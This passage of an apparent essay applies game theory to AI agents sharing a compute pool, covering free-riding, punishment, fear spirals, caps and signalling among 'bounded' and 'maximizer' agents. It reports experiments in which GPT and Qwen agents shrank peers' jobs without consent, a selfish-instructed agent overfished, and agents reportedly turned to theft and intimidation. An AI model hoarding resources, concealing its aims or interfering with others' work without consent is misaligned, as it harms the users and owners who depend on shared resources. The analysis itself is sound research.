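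An agent should therefore pay only if the chance that its payment is decisive is above 4 percent. If it thinks each of the other 98 agents is 50 percent likely to pay, that chance is about 8 percent, so it pays. If its confidence in the others rises to 60 percent, the chance drops to about 1 percent, so it doesn't pay. In one equilibrium, exactly 50 agents pay and the other 49 benefit for free. In another, nobody pays, because no agent can stop the maximizer alone.

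Punishment raises the problem again. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026), which sets groups of language-model agents against each other, a punisher loses 0.3 for each unit of harm it does to its target. At that rate, an agent imposing the penalty of 40 from the attacker's dilemma would lose 12, more than the 10 the attacker took. A victim acting alone would lose by carrying out its threat, and a maximizer would know that. If all ninety-nine shared the punishment, each would lose about 0.12, but each would again prefer to leave it to the others.

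The agents could sign a pact that takes effect only if all of them join, which makes every signature decisive. But they can't tell which of the hundred is the maximizer, and it could block the pact by refusing to sign. Requiring fewer signatures, say 90, would remove its veto but let a few agents benefit without paying. Alternatively, the data center could add the levy to every tenant's bill. That would solve the problem, but it would make everyone depend on an enforcer, which Cankaya's argument was meant to avoid.

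Unlike the players in most models of free-riding, bounded agents value their surplus only as protection, so they have little reason to withhold a small contribution if they trust the pool to work.

### Groups with a greedy minority

In a *public-goods game*, players choose how much to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its money. In the 2026 experiment with costly punishment, six agents play with a multiplier of 1.5, so a contributor gets back only a quarter of each unit it puts in. Every group has three cooperators and three free-riders, so the experiment can't show how a small greedy minority would fare.

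*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies punishment among ten agents that harvest a shared resource. Each agent may inspect a randomly chosen peer and give up some of its own payoff to penalize that peer for exceeding the group's limit. In the version with simple rule-following agents, the limit is the median of what the agents propose, so a few greedy agents can't raise it far. Cooperation in that version faded after the researchers switched punishment off in round 15, which matches a well-documented pattern in human groups.

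Their set-up also shows how monitoring can keep up as a group grows. With ten agents, if all nine peers always inspect someone and always punish a violation, a lone violator has a 65 percent chance of being caught and punished each round. If they inspect only half the time and punish only half of the violations they find, the chance drops to 22 percent. These figures change little in a group of a hundred, because there are more inspectors as well as more agents to inspect. But Gupta and colleagues start whole groups as altruistic or selfish and don't vary the size of a selfish minority.

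*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest experiment to a single maximizer among bounded agents. Five agents running on GPT-4o share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. In one condition, four agents spend three months together before a newcomer joins with instructions to maximize its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

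| | Without the greedy newcomer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the resource lasted all 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival, in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of gains (100 = fully equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

Each condition had fifteen runs, so the difference in the first row is only three runs. The drop in gains is more striking, since one greedy agent in five nearly halved the average. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after the other four talked to it. They contained it to some extent, but persuasion would work less well on a true maximizer, and they had no way to fine or expel it. The experiment tested only one newcomer in a group of five, so it can't show whether one in a hundred would do proportionally less damage.

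Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the share of selfish players in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They had three language models write strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction and turn them into code. They ran 20-round games in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with every mixture of collective and selfish strategies. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, and could not talk to or punish each other.

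In the public-goods game, welfare among the Claude and GPT strategies collapsed only when the collective ones fell to around 40 percent, so those groups could withstand a large selfish minority. Welfare among the Gemini strategies held up even in all-selfish groups, because the selfish strategies still cooperated fairly often. Another game closely resembles paying for a common defense, since everyone benefits if at least half of the players contribute. The Claude strategies did well in that game with only about 40 percent collective players, while GPT's needed about 45 percent and Gemini's about 50. In the third game, where players harvest a shared resource, groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only half of the possible welfare even when all of them were collective, so selfishness did not cause the shortfall.

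These results suggest that one selfish agent in a hundred does little harm at first. The results are more worrying once users can switch to selfish agents. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users over 2,000 generations, with users tending to copy the model and instruction of peers who had higher payoffs.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare |
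|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Common defense | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In the public-goods game with groups of 64, a lone free-rider earns 2.97 a round when everyone else contributes, while each contributor earns 1.97. Without punishment, users notice the gap and switch to free-riding. Small groups do better partly because some consist entirely of cooperators and visibly earn more than the rest. The simulated users have no level of earnings that satisfies them. Owners of bounded agents would have less reason to switch, since an owner whose payroll always runs on time may not care that a neighbor's agent earns more.

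Less controlled evidence also suggests that an agent's good behavior can depend on the agents around it. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) describes simulated towns of ten agents built by Emergence AI. Agents running on Claude reportedly committed no crimes in fifteen days when they had a town to themselves, but took up theft and intimidation in a town they shared with agents running on three other companies' models. Nobody varied the mix of agents in the shared town, and its harsh conditions, which only three agents survived, could explain the change as well as the other agents' influence could.

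A majority can also fail to organize when nobody is greedy. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of 4 to 16 researchers an agent and had the agents share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. None of the agents was deliberately made selfish. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent took any action in teams of four, but only 10 percent did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figure fell from 82 to 25 percent. Confusion about who should go first is at least as likely an explanation as free-riding, because an agent that never acts also fails to run its own user's jobs. Adding a team lead improved results at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice.

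Paliskara and colleagues also found that the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank their peers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while agents running on Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. When one agent uses too many resources, a group may do worse if none of its members will cut that agent off without its consent.

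Politeness may keep agents from expelling a maximizer. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents shared a fishery and voted on rules they wrote as short programs, which could fine members or remove them from the group. When the fishery couldn't support everyone, the agents readily drafted rules that would remove members but almost never passed them. The members facing removal had done nothing wrong, so a vote to expel a proven thief might go differently.

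More capable models may not solve this by themselves. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they would have lost nothing by it. The experiments that let agents punish one another keep the share of greedy agents fixed or make whole groups selfish, while the one that systematically varies that share allows no punishment. None of them measures how small a greedy minority must be for the majority to contain it through punishment.

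## What decides whether fear spreads from agent to agent

Even if the majority can't punish a maximizer, one maximizer among a hundred agents can exploit only the few it meets. When fear spreads through a data center, most of the hoarding comes from the other ninety-nine. The threshold view and the contagion view both assume that those agents prefer mutual restraint and weigh the odds correctly, but the two views differ on whether the agents become afraid. Whether fear spreads depends on how the agents differ from one another and on whether a rival's accumulation makes an agent want to accumulate too.

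### Gaps in the range of costs

The security seekers in Kydd's model are all alike, so fear doesn't spread among them. Fear can spread in Baliga and Sjöström's model because its agents form a continuous range, but even a small gap in that range can stop it from spreading.

In the example where 1 percent of maximizers set everyone accumulating, *m* (the gain from accumulating alone) was 0.1, *d* (the loss from being exploited) was 10, and costs ranged evenly from 0 to 9.9. The chain began with the 1 percent of agents whose costs lay between 0.1 and 0.2. Suppose their costs were just above 0.2 instead. If only the maximizers accumulate, a bounded agent joins them when its cost is at most 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10, or 0.199. No bounded agent has a cost that low, so fear does not spread and restraint is possible for all of them, even though only one agent in a hundred has changed slightly.

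A small change in one person can determine whether action spreads through a crowd. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before that person does. If a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first and everyone else eventually follows. If the person with threshold 1 has threshold 2 instead, the first person acts alone. The average threshold is almost the same in both crowds, so it is a poor predictor of what either will do.

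A narrow gap gives weak protection. Universal accumulation remains an equilibrium because every bounded agent prefers accumulating to being exploited. Restraint can also collapse if the agents slightly overestimate the danger. If they expected 2 percent of their rivals to accumulate, rather than 1 percent, the agents with costs just above 0.2 would accumulate too, and the chain would resume.

If the most nervous bounded agent has a cost of *c*₀, restraint survives as long as the share of accumulators stays below (*c*₀ − *m*)/(*d* − *m*). That limit is about 1 percent for *c*₀ = 0.2, 9 percent for *c*₀ = 1 and 49 percent for *c*₀ = 5. It is the trust threshold for the most nervous bounded agent instead of a typical one. When all bounded agents are alike, the most nervous one is also typical, so the threshold view works without distinguishing them.

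Fear can also stop spreading without a gap if nervous agents are rare. Suppose the fraction of agents with a cost of at most *c* is (*c*/9.9)², and *m* is 0.99, so that 1 percent are again maximizers. In one equilibrium, only about 1.2 percent of agents accumulate, because the bounded agents who take fright are too few to frighten many others.

### How varied AI agents are

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 prominent agents, found that nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. If training largely determined how reluctant an agent was to hoard, reluctance would cluster around a few values. Suppose 95 percent of agents had a reluctance between 4 and 6, while the other 5 percent could have any value and might include maximizers. Even if that entire 5 percent hoarded, another agent would join them only if its reluctance were below about 0.6, so none of the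 95 percent would. The smaller group would have to grow to 39 percent of the population before even the least reluctant agent in the larger group began to hoard.

Fear could also spread through one family of models without reaching the next. Suppose 1 percent of agents are maximizers and the rest belong to three equally large families. Costs range evenly from 0.1 to 2 in the first family, from 4 to 6 in the second, and from 7 to 9 in the third. Fear of the maximizers spreads through the entire first family, and 34 percent of agents end up accumulating. When that many accumulate, only agents with costs up to about 3.5 want to do the same, so fear need not spread to the other two families.

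However, what an agent gives up when it buys compute instead of working depends on more than its model. Other companies usually add software that supplies tools and coordinates the work, as the AI Agent Index describes, and owners add their own instructions. One copy of a model might run a payroll due on Friday while another indexes old newspapers, so the two would give up different things.

Fear can also spread when an agent is certain that 99 percent of its rivals prefer mutual restraint, because it may still not know how strongly they prefer it. Contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model depends on uncertainty about the sizes of the payoffs, not their order. Public documents do little to reduce this uncertainty about AI agents. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries it tried to fill in.

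We can learn something about such a population from a model of two states, because Morris and Shin's *Heterogeneity and Uniqueness in Interaction Games* treats games with uncertain payoffs and games between randomly matched agents as special cases of the same kind of game. For agents with many owners and tasks, a continuous range of costs seems a better assumption. A company running thousands of copies on identical work is closer to Kydd's case, although copies may also learn about one another by examining themselves.

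### Agents that restrain themselves whatever happens

An agent whose cost exceeds *d*, as the catalogue agent's might, would rather be exploited than accumulate. Such an agent is an *unconditional restrainer*, the opposite of a maximizer.

Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, work out what happens when a population contains both extremes. Let costs range evenly from 0 to *M*, with *M* greater than *d*. If agents with costs below *x* accumulate, they make up a fraction *x*/*M* of the population. An agent exactly at the cutoff is indifferent, so

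*x* = *m* + (*x*/*M*)(*d* − *m*).

Solving for the fraction that accumulates gives

*x*/*M* = *m*/(*M* − *d* + *m*).

The table keeps *m* = 0.1 and *d* = 10. In its first row every cost is below *d*, so the formula doesn't apply and everyone accumulates.

| Highest cost, *M* | Maximizers | Unconditional restrainers | Share accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 1.0% | none | 100% |
| 10.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 50% |
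| 10.5 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 17% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 50% | 1.0% |

Maximizers make up *m*/*M* of the population, and unconditional restrainers make up (*M* − *d*)/*M*. The share of agents that accumulate therefore equals the number of maximizers divided by the combined number of maximizers and unconditional restrainers. If the two groups are equal in size, half of all agents accumulate, whether each group is 1 percent or 0.01 percent of the population. In this model, a tiny share of maximizers is dangerous when the share of unconditional restrainers is also tiny.

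These restrainers calm their neighbors much as maximizers frighten theirs. With *M* = 10.5, every agent knows that at least 4.8 percent of rivals will restrain themselves. An agent with a cost above about 9.5 therefore won't accumulate, since it would do so only if it were nearly certain that its rival would too. About 9 percent of agents now restrain themselves, which reassures agents with costs above about 9.1, and so on. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström 2009) calls this a benign spiral. It meets the spiral of fear at a cost of 1.75, leaving only one equilibrium. A gap in the range of costs only makes restraint possible, but here agents that reason correctly can't all end up accumulating. With unconditional restrainers, no maximizers, and costs that vary widely enough, universal restraint is the only equilibrium.

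The share of agents that accumulate is sensitive to *d*, the loss from exploitation. With *M* = 10.5, raising *d* from 10 to 10.4 turns most of the unconditional restrainers into agents that could accumulate out of fear, and the share accumulating rises from 17 to 50 percent. Lowering *d* can help just as much. Suppose the data center compensated exploited agents for half of their loss in the original population, where costs go up to 9.9. This would reduce *d* to 5, and only 2 percent would accumulate instead of everyone, even though 1 percent would still be maximizers. The data center would pay out about 0.1 per agent in each encounter, provided that agents couldn't fake their losses.

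### Who should carry a cap

A hard resource cap, like the one Tang proposes, makes an agent an unconditional restrainer by taking away its choice. Suppose owners cap a random 5 percent of the original population and everyone knows it. An uncapped agent then accumulates only if its cost is below 2, and the share accumulating falls from 100 percent to 19 percent. Capping 2 percent lowers it to about half. Capping 1 percent isn't quite enough, and every uncapped agent still accumulates.

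A capped agent loses 10 whenever it meets an accumulator. When 1 percent of agents have caps, each of them loses 9.9 on average per encounter, about twice what the average agent loses when everyone hoards. When 5 percent have caps, the average loss falls to 1.9. The first owners to cap their agents would therefore take large losses, which would shrink only if other owners followed, and most of the benefit would go to agents without caps.

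It also matters which agents are capped. If owners volunteered, those whose agents had the highest costs would probably come forward first, because their agents have the least use for the freedom to hoard. But those agents are at the end of the chain, so if only the 5 percent with the highest costs were capped, the other 95 percent would still frighten one another and all accumulate. Capping only the bounded agents with costs between 0.1 and 0.2 would break the chain where it starts. The other bounded agents could then restrain themselves, and each capped agent would be only about 0.05 worse off per encounter than if it had been free to accumulate. Universal accumulation by the uncapped agents would remain an equilibrium, so this policy works only if agents also expect it to. It also requires someone to identify the agents to cap, which have little reason to reveal themselves if they would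 be capped as a result.

### When a rival's strength makes an agent back down

In the cases so far, a rival's accumulation has made an agent more inclined to accumulate. Economists call such actions *strategic complements*. If a rival's accumulation instead makes an agent less inclined to accumulate, the actions are *strategic substitutes*. The game of chicken works this way, since a driver who expects the other to keep going does better to swerve.

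*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives both cases from one model of two states disputing a territory. To apply the model to AI agents, suppose two agents each hold half of a pool of compute. Each can leave the division alone or claim more, and claiming has a drawback whose size only the claimant knows. If both claim more, they fight, both suffer damage, and each has an even chance of winning the whole pool. If only one does, the other can accept what the claim leaves it or fight at a disadvantage. The claimant therefore demands the most its rival would give up without fighting.

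Suppose each agent's utility is the square root of its share of the pool, so that half is worth 0.71 and the whole is worth 1. An agent with half would like the rest, but values it less than the half it has. The table shows what an agent gains by claiming, before subtracting its private cost.

| First mover's chance of winning | Damage from a fight | Gain if the rival claims | Gain if the rival restrains | Actions are |
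|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | complements |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | substitutes |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.29 | substitutes |

In the top row, an agent that waits for its rival to claim has only a 10 percent chance of winning a fight. Resisting would bring it an expected 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so it surrenders everything. If it had claimed at the same time as its rival, it would have expected 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. An agent that fears its rival will claim therefore has a good reason to claim too. If the first mover wins only 60 percent of fights, waiting is less dangerous, because the agent can resist and expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If a fight does 0.4 damage, an agent that claims at the same time as its rival expects only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

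If private costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 33 percent of agents claim in the top row. Only 29 percent would claim if they were sure their rivals would restrain themselves, so fear adds 4 points. In the bottom row, the possibility of meeting another claimant lowers the figure from 29 percent to 25. Baliga and Sjöström describe this as uncertainty keeping greed in check. In that case, if one more agent in a hundred were a maximizer, the other agents would be slightly *less* likely to claim.

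This peace can still be bad for bounded agents. In the bottom row, an agent that restrains itself and meets a claimant surrenders its whole half without a fight. The maximizers get what they want, and the peace lasts because resisting would leave the other agents worse off. A reputation for hostility also helps the maximizers. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* finds that when actions are complements, the less hostile player becomes more willing to act aggressively because it feels more threatened, while under substitutes it becomes more willing to back down.

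More destructive fights can lead more agents to make claims. If damage in the middle row rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of agents that claim rises from 22 to 24 percent, because a rival gives up more to avoid a fight. This damage falls on both sides, whereas the penalties in the attacker's dilemma fall only on the attacker.

### Cheap defense and fast attacks

Unlike the agent in the table, a bounded agent with a hard ceiling gains nothing by claiming more from a restrained rival if half of the pool is all it needs. If the rival claims, the agent still gains 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10 in the three rows by claiming too. Actions are therefore complements for it in every row, and fear is its only reason to claim. Baliga and Sjöström similarly conclude that only risk-averse players are in stag hunts. In their model, a maximizer whose utility equals its holdings is never in one, because any damage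 from fighting makes a rival's strength a reason to back down.

The offense–defense balance then determines how far fear spreads. Suppose 1 percent of agents are maximizers whose private costs are low enough that they claim whatever others do. The rest have a hard ceiling and private costs spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and frightened agents claim as much as maximizers do. In the top row, fear spreads until every agent claims. In the other two rows, any bounded agent with a cost above 0.10 holds back whatever others do, and only 1.3 percent of agents claim.

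This result holds only if attacks leave time to give way, as Baliga and Sjöström point out. If a surprise attack leads straight to a fight, high damage no longer calms anyone, because it makes peace more valuable without making waiting safer. In the bottom row, an agent with the square-root utility would then lose 0.21 by attacking a peaceful rival but gain 0.40 by attacking one that was about to attack. Kydd, in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), likewise holds that two security seekers are in danger of war only if striking first brings an advantage. AI agents that can seize a pool of compute within milliseconds may leave no time for concessions, so they may be closer to this case than states disputing a border are.

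States have misjudged which case they were in. Before the First World War, many in Germany and Britain believed that attackers had the upper hand, but trench warfare favored the defender and made fighting long and costly. Baliga and Sjöström cite this as an example of how a policy based on the wrong model can backfire. They add that missile defense could push states toward either case, depending on whether it mainly reduces the damage from a conflict or the advantage of moving first.

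A data center's operator faces a similar choice. Suppose the center's agents have the square-root utility and private costs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The center starts in the bottom row of the table. If the operator installs backups that cut the damage from a fight from 0.4 to 0.1, the center moves to the top row, and the share of agents that claim rises from 25 to 33 percent. If the operator then imposes a waiting period that cuts the first mover's chance of winning from 90 to 60 percent, the center moves to the middle row, and the share falls to 22 percent. The operator would do better to introduce the waiting period before the backups.

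## Whether bounded agents can prove that they are bounded

Waiting periods can slow the spread of fear, but most of the hoarding in the data center would never start if the ninety-nine bounded agents could show one another that they are bounded. Saying so isn't enough, since the maximizer can say the same. *Reassurance* requires an act that a maximizer would not find worth imitating.

### A smaller round first

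The best-known way for an agent to prove that it is bounded comes from Kydd's 2000 article and chapter 7 of his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Two agents play the game of accumulation and restraint twice, and each sees the other's first move before making its second. Each first-round payoff equals the second-round payoff multiplied by a weight λ, so if λ is one half, the first round matters half as much as the second.

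Suppose that second-round payoffs are the usual 2, 1, 0 and −1, and that trust is 0.2. If this were the only round, a bounded agent would accumulate, because 0.2 is below the trust threshold of one half. Now suppose that a round with λ = 0.5 comes first, and that everyone knows bounded agents restrain themselves in it and maximizers don't.

A bounded agent that restrains itself in the first round has a 20 percent chance of gaining 1 and an 80 percent chance of losing 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.2. But if its rival also shows restraint, each learns that the other is bounded, and both get 2 in the second round. This 20 percent chance of getting 2 adds 0.4, which brings the expected total to 0.2. If the agent accumulated in the first round instead, it would expect only 0.1, and its rival would then take it for a maximizer and accumulate against it.

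A maximizer that accumulates in the first round expects to gain 0.2 then and nothing afterwards. If it imitated a bounded agent, it would expect to lose 0.3 in the first round and gain 0.4 in the second by exploiting a trusting rival, for a total of 0.1. It therefore accumulates in the first round, which reveals that it is a maximizer.

| Weight of first round, λ | Bounded agent restrains | Bounded agent accumulates | Maximizer restrains | Maximizer accumulates |
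|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

The table gives each agent's expected total over both rounds if its first move determines whether its rival trusts it. At λ = 0.2 a maximizer also prefers restraint, so restraint is no longer good evidence that an agent is bounded. At λ = 1 even a bounded agent finds restraint too risky.

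Some suitable weight exists for any positive level of trust, because restraint in the first round always costs a maximizer more. Both kinds of agent give up λ by showing restraint when their rival accumulates. When the rival shows restraint, a maximizer gives up another λ that it could have gained by exploiting it, whereas a bounded agent is better off by λ. On average the maximizer gives up λ and the bounded agent only λ(1 − 2*t*), where *t* is trust. Both stand to gain 2*t* in the second round from a rival that believes them. For trust below one half, the two kinds of agent therefore behave differently if

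2*t* ≤ λ ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

| Trust | Lowest workable λ | Highest workable λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.0200 | 0.0204 |

The range never disappears, but at very low trust it becomes too narrow to be of much use. Offensive realists call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that real conditions often fall inside the range. Two AI agents could set the stakes more exactly than two governments, for instance by each leaving a measured block of compute untouched, but they would still have to know how much they trust each other.

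Outside the range, Kydd's model has other equilibria. If trust is below one half and λ is too low, some maximizers imitate bounded agents. With trust of 0.2 and λ = 0.3, one maximizer in eight shows restraint in the first round, so a rival that showed restraint is 67 percent likely to be bounded. After mutual restraint, bounded agents show restraint again only three times in four. If λ is too high, everyone accumulates in both rounds. If trust is above one half and λ is below 2*t*, every agent shows restraint in the first round, and the maximizers exploit the others in the second.

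That last case matters most when maximizers are a small share of the agents. If one agent in a hundred is a maximizer and everyone knows this share, λ must be at least 1.98 before the maximizer reveals itself. In any smaller test, it behaves like the bounded agents. With the original payoffs, this concealment makes little difference, because a bounded agent with 99 percent trust will show restraint anyway.

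Agents with more to lose can gain a great deal from a first round. Suppose an agent loses 99 if it is exploited, so its trust threshold is 0.99, and it thinks that 2 percent of its rivals are maximizers. With only one round, it would accumulate. If maximizers also stand to lose 99, any λ between about 0.66 and 1.96 separates the two kinds. But at λ = 0.7, the bounded agent has to accept a 2 percent chance of losing 69 before it learns which kind of rival it faces. A payroll agent whose owner would shut it down after one missed payday might be gone before it could use what it learned.

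### What people did in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each. In every game, a computer paired the players at random and gave each the payoffs of either a bounded agent or a maximizer. Players knew their own type and the probability that their partner was bounded, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round had a weight of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. In the second round, a bounded player earned $1 if both players showed restraint, $0.67 if only that player accumulated, $0.33 if both accumulated and nothing if only the partner accumulated. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type, earning $0.50 if they were right, and stated how confident they were.

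Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favored cooperation because preliminary trials with only the lowest level of trust had produced far less cooperation than the model predicts. In 17 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, the model predicts that bounded players will show restraint in the first round. In 14 of them, it predicts that every pair of bounded players will show restraint in the second round.

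The signals worked as predicted. As the stakes rose, both types showed less restraint in the first round, but maximizers abandoned it at lower stakes than bounded players did. The share of restrained players who were bounded rose from under 60 percent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 percent at the highest. Their partners' trust also rose more after restraint at higher stakes. Pairs of bounded players reached mutual restraint in the second round most often when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

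The rates were much lower than predicted, though. With all levels of trust combined, mutual restraint between bounded players peaked at just over 40 percent, at a weight of 0.6. Under the most favorable conditions, with trust of two thirds and a weight of 1, it reached 54 percent, where the model predicts 100. With trust of one third, bounded pairs failed to reach mutual restraint 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at weights from 0.4 to 1. Kydd had written that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with." His model implies a narrower range of workable stakes at low trust, as Yoder and Haynes acknowledge, but low trust hindered the players much more than that would explain.

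Excessive pessimism seems to explain part of the shortfall. Bounded players accumulated 43 percent of the time in conditions where restraint was their best first move, even allowing for how people actually played. At the highest level of trust and a weight of 0.6, this lowered their expected earnings from $0.91 to $0.65. The players who made this mistake guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for players who had shown restraint, and their trust rose less when a partner showed restraint. A dislike of risk wouldn't make their guesses worse, though it may have led some of them to accumulate. Players' behavior hardly changed with practice over a session.

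Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a disposition only some people have. An AI agent need not share it, but if a bounded agent's rival has learned to expect the worst, from human examples or otherwise, the agent can send a good signal that it is bounded and gain nothing from it.

### Messages that cost nothing

Kydd's signals work because they are risky to send. Baliga and Sjöström show that messages can sometimes prevent an arms race even when they don't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs. They start from the game in which a tiny share of maximizers leads everyone to accumulate, and let both players send the message "Dove" or "Hawk" before they act.

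This looks hopeless at first, because every player, whatever its own plans, wants its rival to show restraint. If only aggressive players sent "Hawk," their rivals would arm against them, so the aggressive players would send "Dove" instead. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone still accumulates when a single cutoff separates aggressive players, who send "Hawk," from peaceful ones, who send "Dove."

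Their solution divides agents into three groups by cost of accumulating. Agents with the lowest cost, including every maximizer, are "very tough." Those in a narrow band just above them are "fairly tough," and the rest are "normal." The very tough and normal agents send "Dove," while the fairly tough send "Hawk."

| Agent | Rival is very tough | Rival is fairly tough | Rival is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
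| Very tough ("Dove") | Both accumulate | Both accumulate | Only the agent accumulates |
| Fairly tough ("Hawk") | Both accumulate | Both restrain | Both accumulate |
| Normal ("Dove") | Only the rival accumulates | Both accumulate | Both restrain |

The most and the least aggressive agents send the same message because both mainly want to lower the chance that their rival accumulates. A very tough agent has already decided to accumulate and wants its rival to be defenseless. A normal agent hopes for mutual restraint and is so averse to accumulating that it will accept some risk of being exploited. Both send "Dove" because most rivals are normal and respond to it with restraint.

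A fairly tough agent cares more about matching its rival's action. It would gladly join in mutual restraint, but it would much rather accumulate than risk exploitation. After sending "Hawk," it knows what its rival will do. If the rival also sent "Hawk," both are willing to show restraint. Otherwise, both accumulate.

These messages stop contagion by opening a gap in the range of costs. Once two agents have exchanged "Dove," each knows that the other isn't fairly tough. Without fairly tough agents to pass fear from the very tough to the normal, normal agents can show restraint. The gap can be tiny. In the earlier example, exploitation costs 10, other agents' costs of accumulating range evenly up to 9.9, and one agent in ten thousand is a maximizer. By Baliga and Sjöström's equations, only agents with costs between about 0.86 and 0.87 are then fairly tough, roughly one in a thousand.

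| Share of maximizers | Accumulating without messages | Accumulating with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 9% |
| 0.0001% | 100% | 1% |

Messages can therefore reduce the chance of an arms race from certainty to nearly zero, but in this population they do so only when maximizers are extremely rare. If one agent in a hundred is a maximizer, two in five agents still accumulate. The agents also need to understand the messages in the same way. If everyone ignores the messages, no agent has a reason to send one rather than the other, and the arms race returns. Baliga and Sjöström find another equilibrium with informative messages, in which mutual restraint occurs only about half the time even when maximizers are vanishingly rare.

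Sending the message "Dove" does not prove that an agent is bounded, because a maximizer sends it too and stays hidden until it acts. Baliga and Sjöström show that any exchange of costless messages that prevents universal accumulation must leave the maximizer some victims. Their historical example is the naval accord of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. Britain could not easily judge Germany's real strength and decided that trusting him was worth the risk. Britain had tried something similar in 1912, when Churchill proposed a pause in shipbuilding, but the Germans took a hawkish line and the race went on.

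### When the doubt is about shared conditions

Talk may achieve nothing when agents are unsure about their circumstances rather than each other's motives. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, study two countries that don't know exactly how much military technology favors attack. If it favors attack enough, even a peaceful country does better by arming when its rival does not. Otherwise, the two countries are in a stag hunt. Each country makes its own estimate, which may differ slightly from the other's.

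Suppose two bounded agents in the data center each measure its safety margin, which is how well its safeguards protect their reserves. If the margin is above zero, each agent prefers mutual restraint. Otherwise, each prefers to accumulate regardless of what the other does. One agent measures the margin exactly, but the other's reading may be off by up to 1 point in either direction. An agent that shows restraint while the other accumulates ends up with −9, so each will show restraint only if it is at least 90 percent sure that the other will.

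An agent that reads less than −1 knows that the margin is below zero and accumulates. An agent that reads *x* thinks the other's reading is equally likely to be anywhere from *x* − 1 to *x* + 1, so it can be 90 percent sure that the other reads above −1 only if *x* is at least −0.2. But then the other agent will also accumulate if it reads less than −0.2, which raises the lowest reading at which an agent can hold back to 0.6. The same reasoning raises it to 1.4, then 2.2, and so on without end.

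So even if both agents read 50, they accumulate. Each is certain that mutual restraint would suit them both, and that the other is certain of this too. But far enough up the chain of what each thinks the other thinks, they are no longer certain, and that doubt undermines restraint at every level below. More precise instruments don't help as long as any error remains. Acharya and Ramsay regard the endless chain as a metaphor for the suspicion leaders feel, and don't suppose that anyone reasons through it literally. The argument fails with the original payoffs, where the trust threshold is exactly one half, because the lowest reading doesn't rise.

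Acharya and Ramsay then let the countries send messages. If only one country can send them, the result does not change, whatever finite number of messages it can choose from. If both can choose between two messages, as in Baliga and Sjöström's game, the chance of cooperation is still zero, provided that a country gains little by reciprocating cooperation instead of exploiting it. The payoffs in the data center example meet this condition. In Baliga and Sjöström's game, agents with different private costs want different things from a message, so they choose different ones. Here, agents with worrying estimates and agents with comforting ones both want their rival to show restraint, so they send whatever message best achieves that.

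The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of doubt. Acharya and Ramsay think their model fits the approach to the First World War, when states misjudged the advantage of attacking, but not the approach to the Second, when the doubt was about Germany's aims. They leave open whether a richer exchange of messages could succeed and suspect that costly signals often would. Agents that share a data center may have a simpler remedy. If the operator measured the safety margin once and displayed the result to everyone, each agent would know that the others had seen the same number, and the chain of doubts couldn't start.

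### Reading an AI agent's aims

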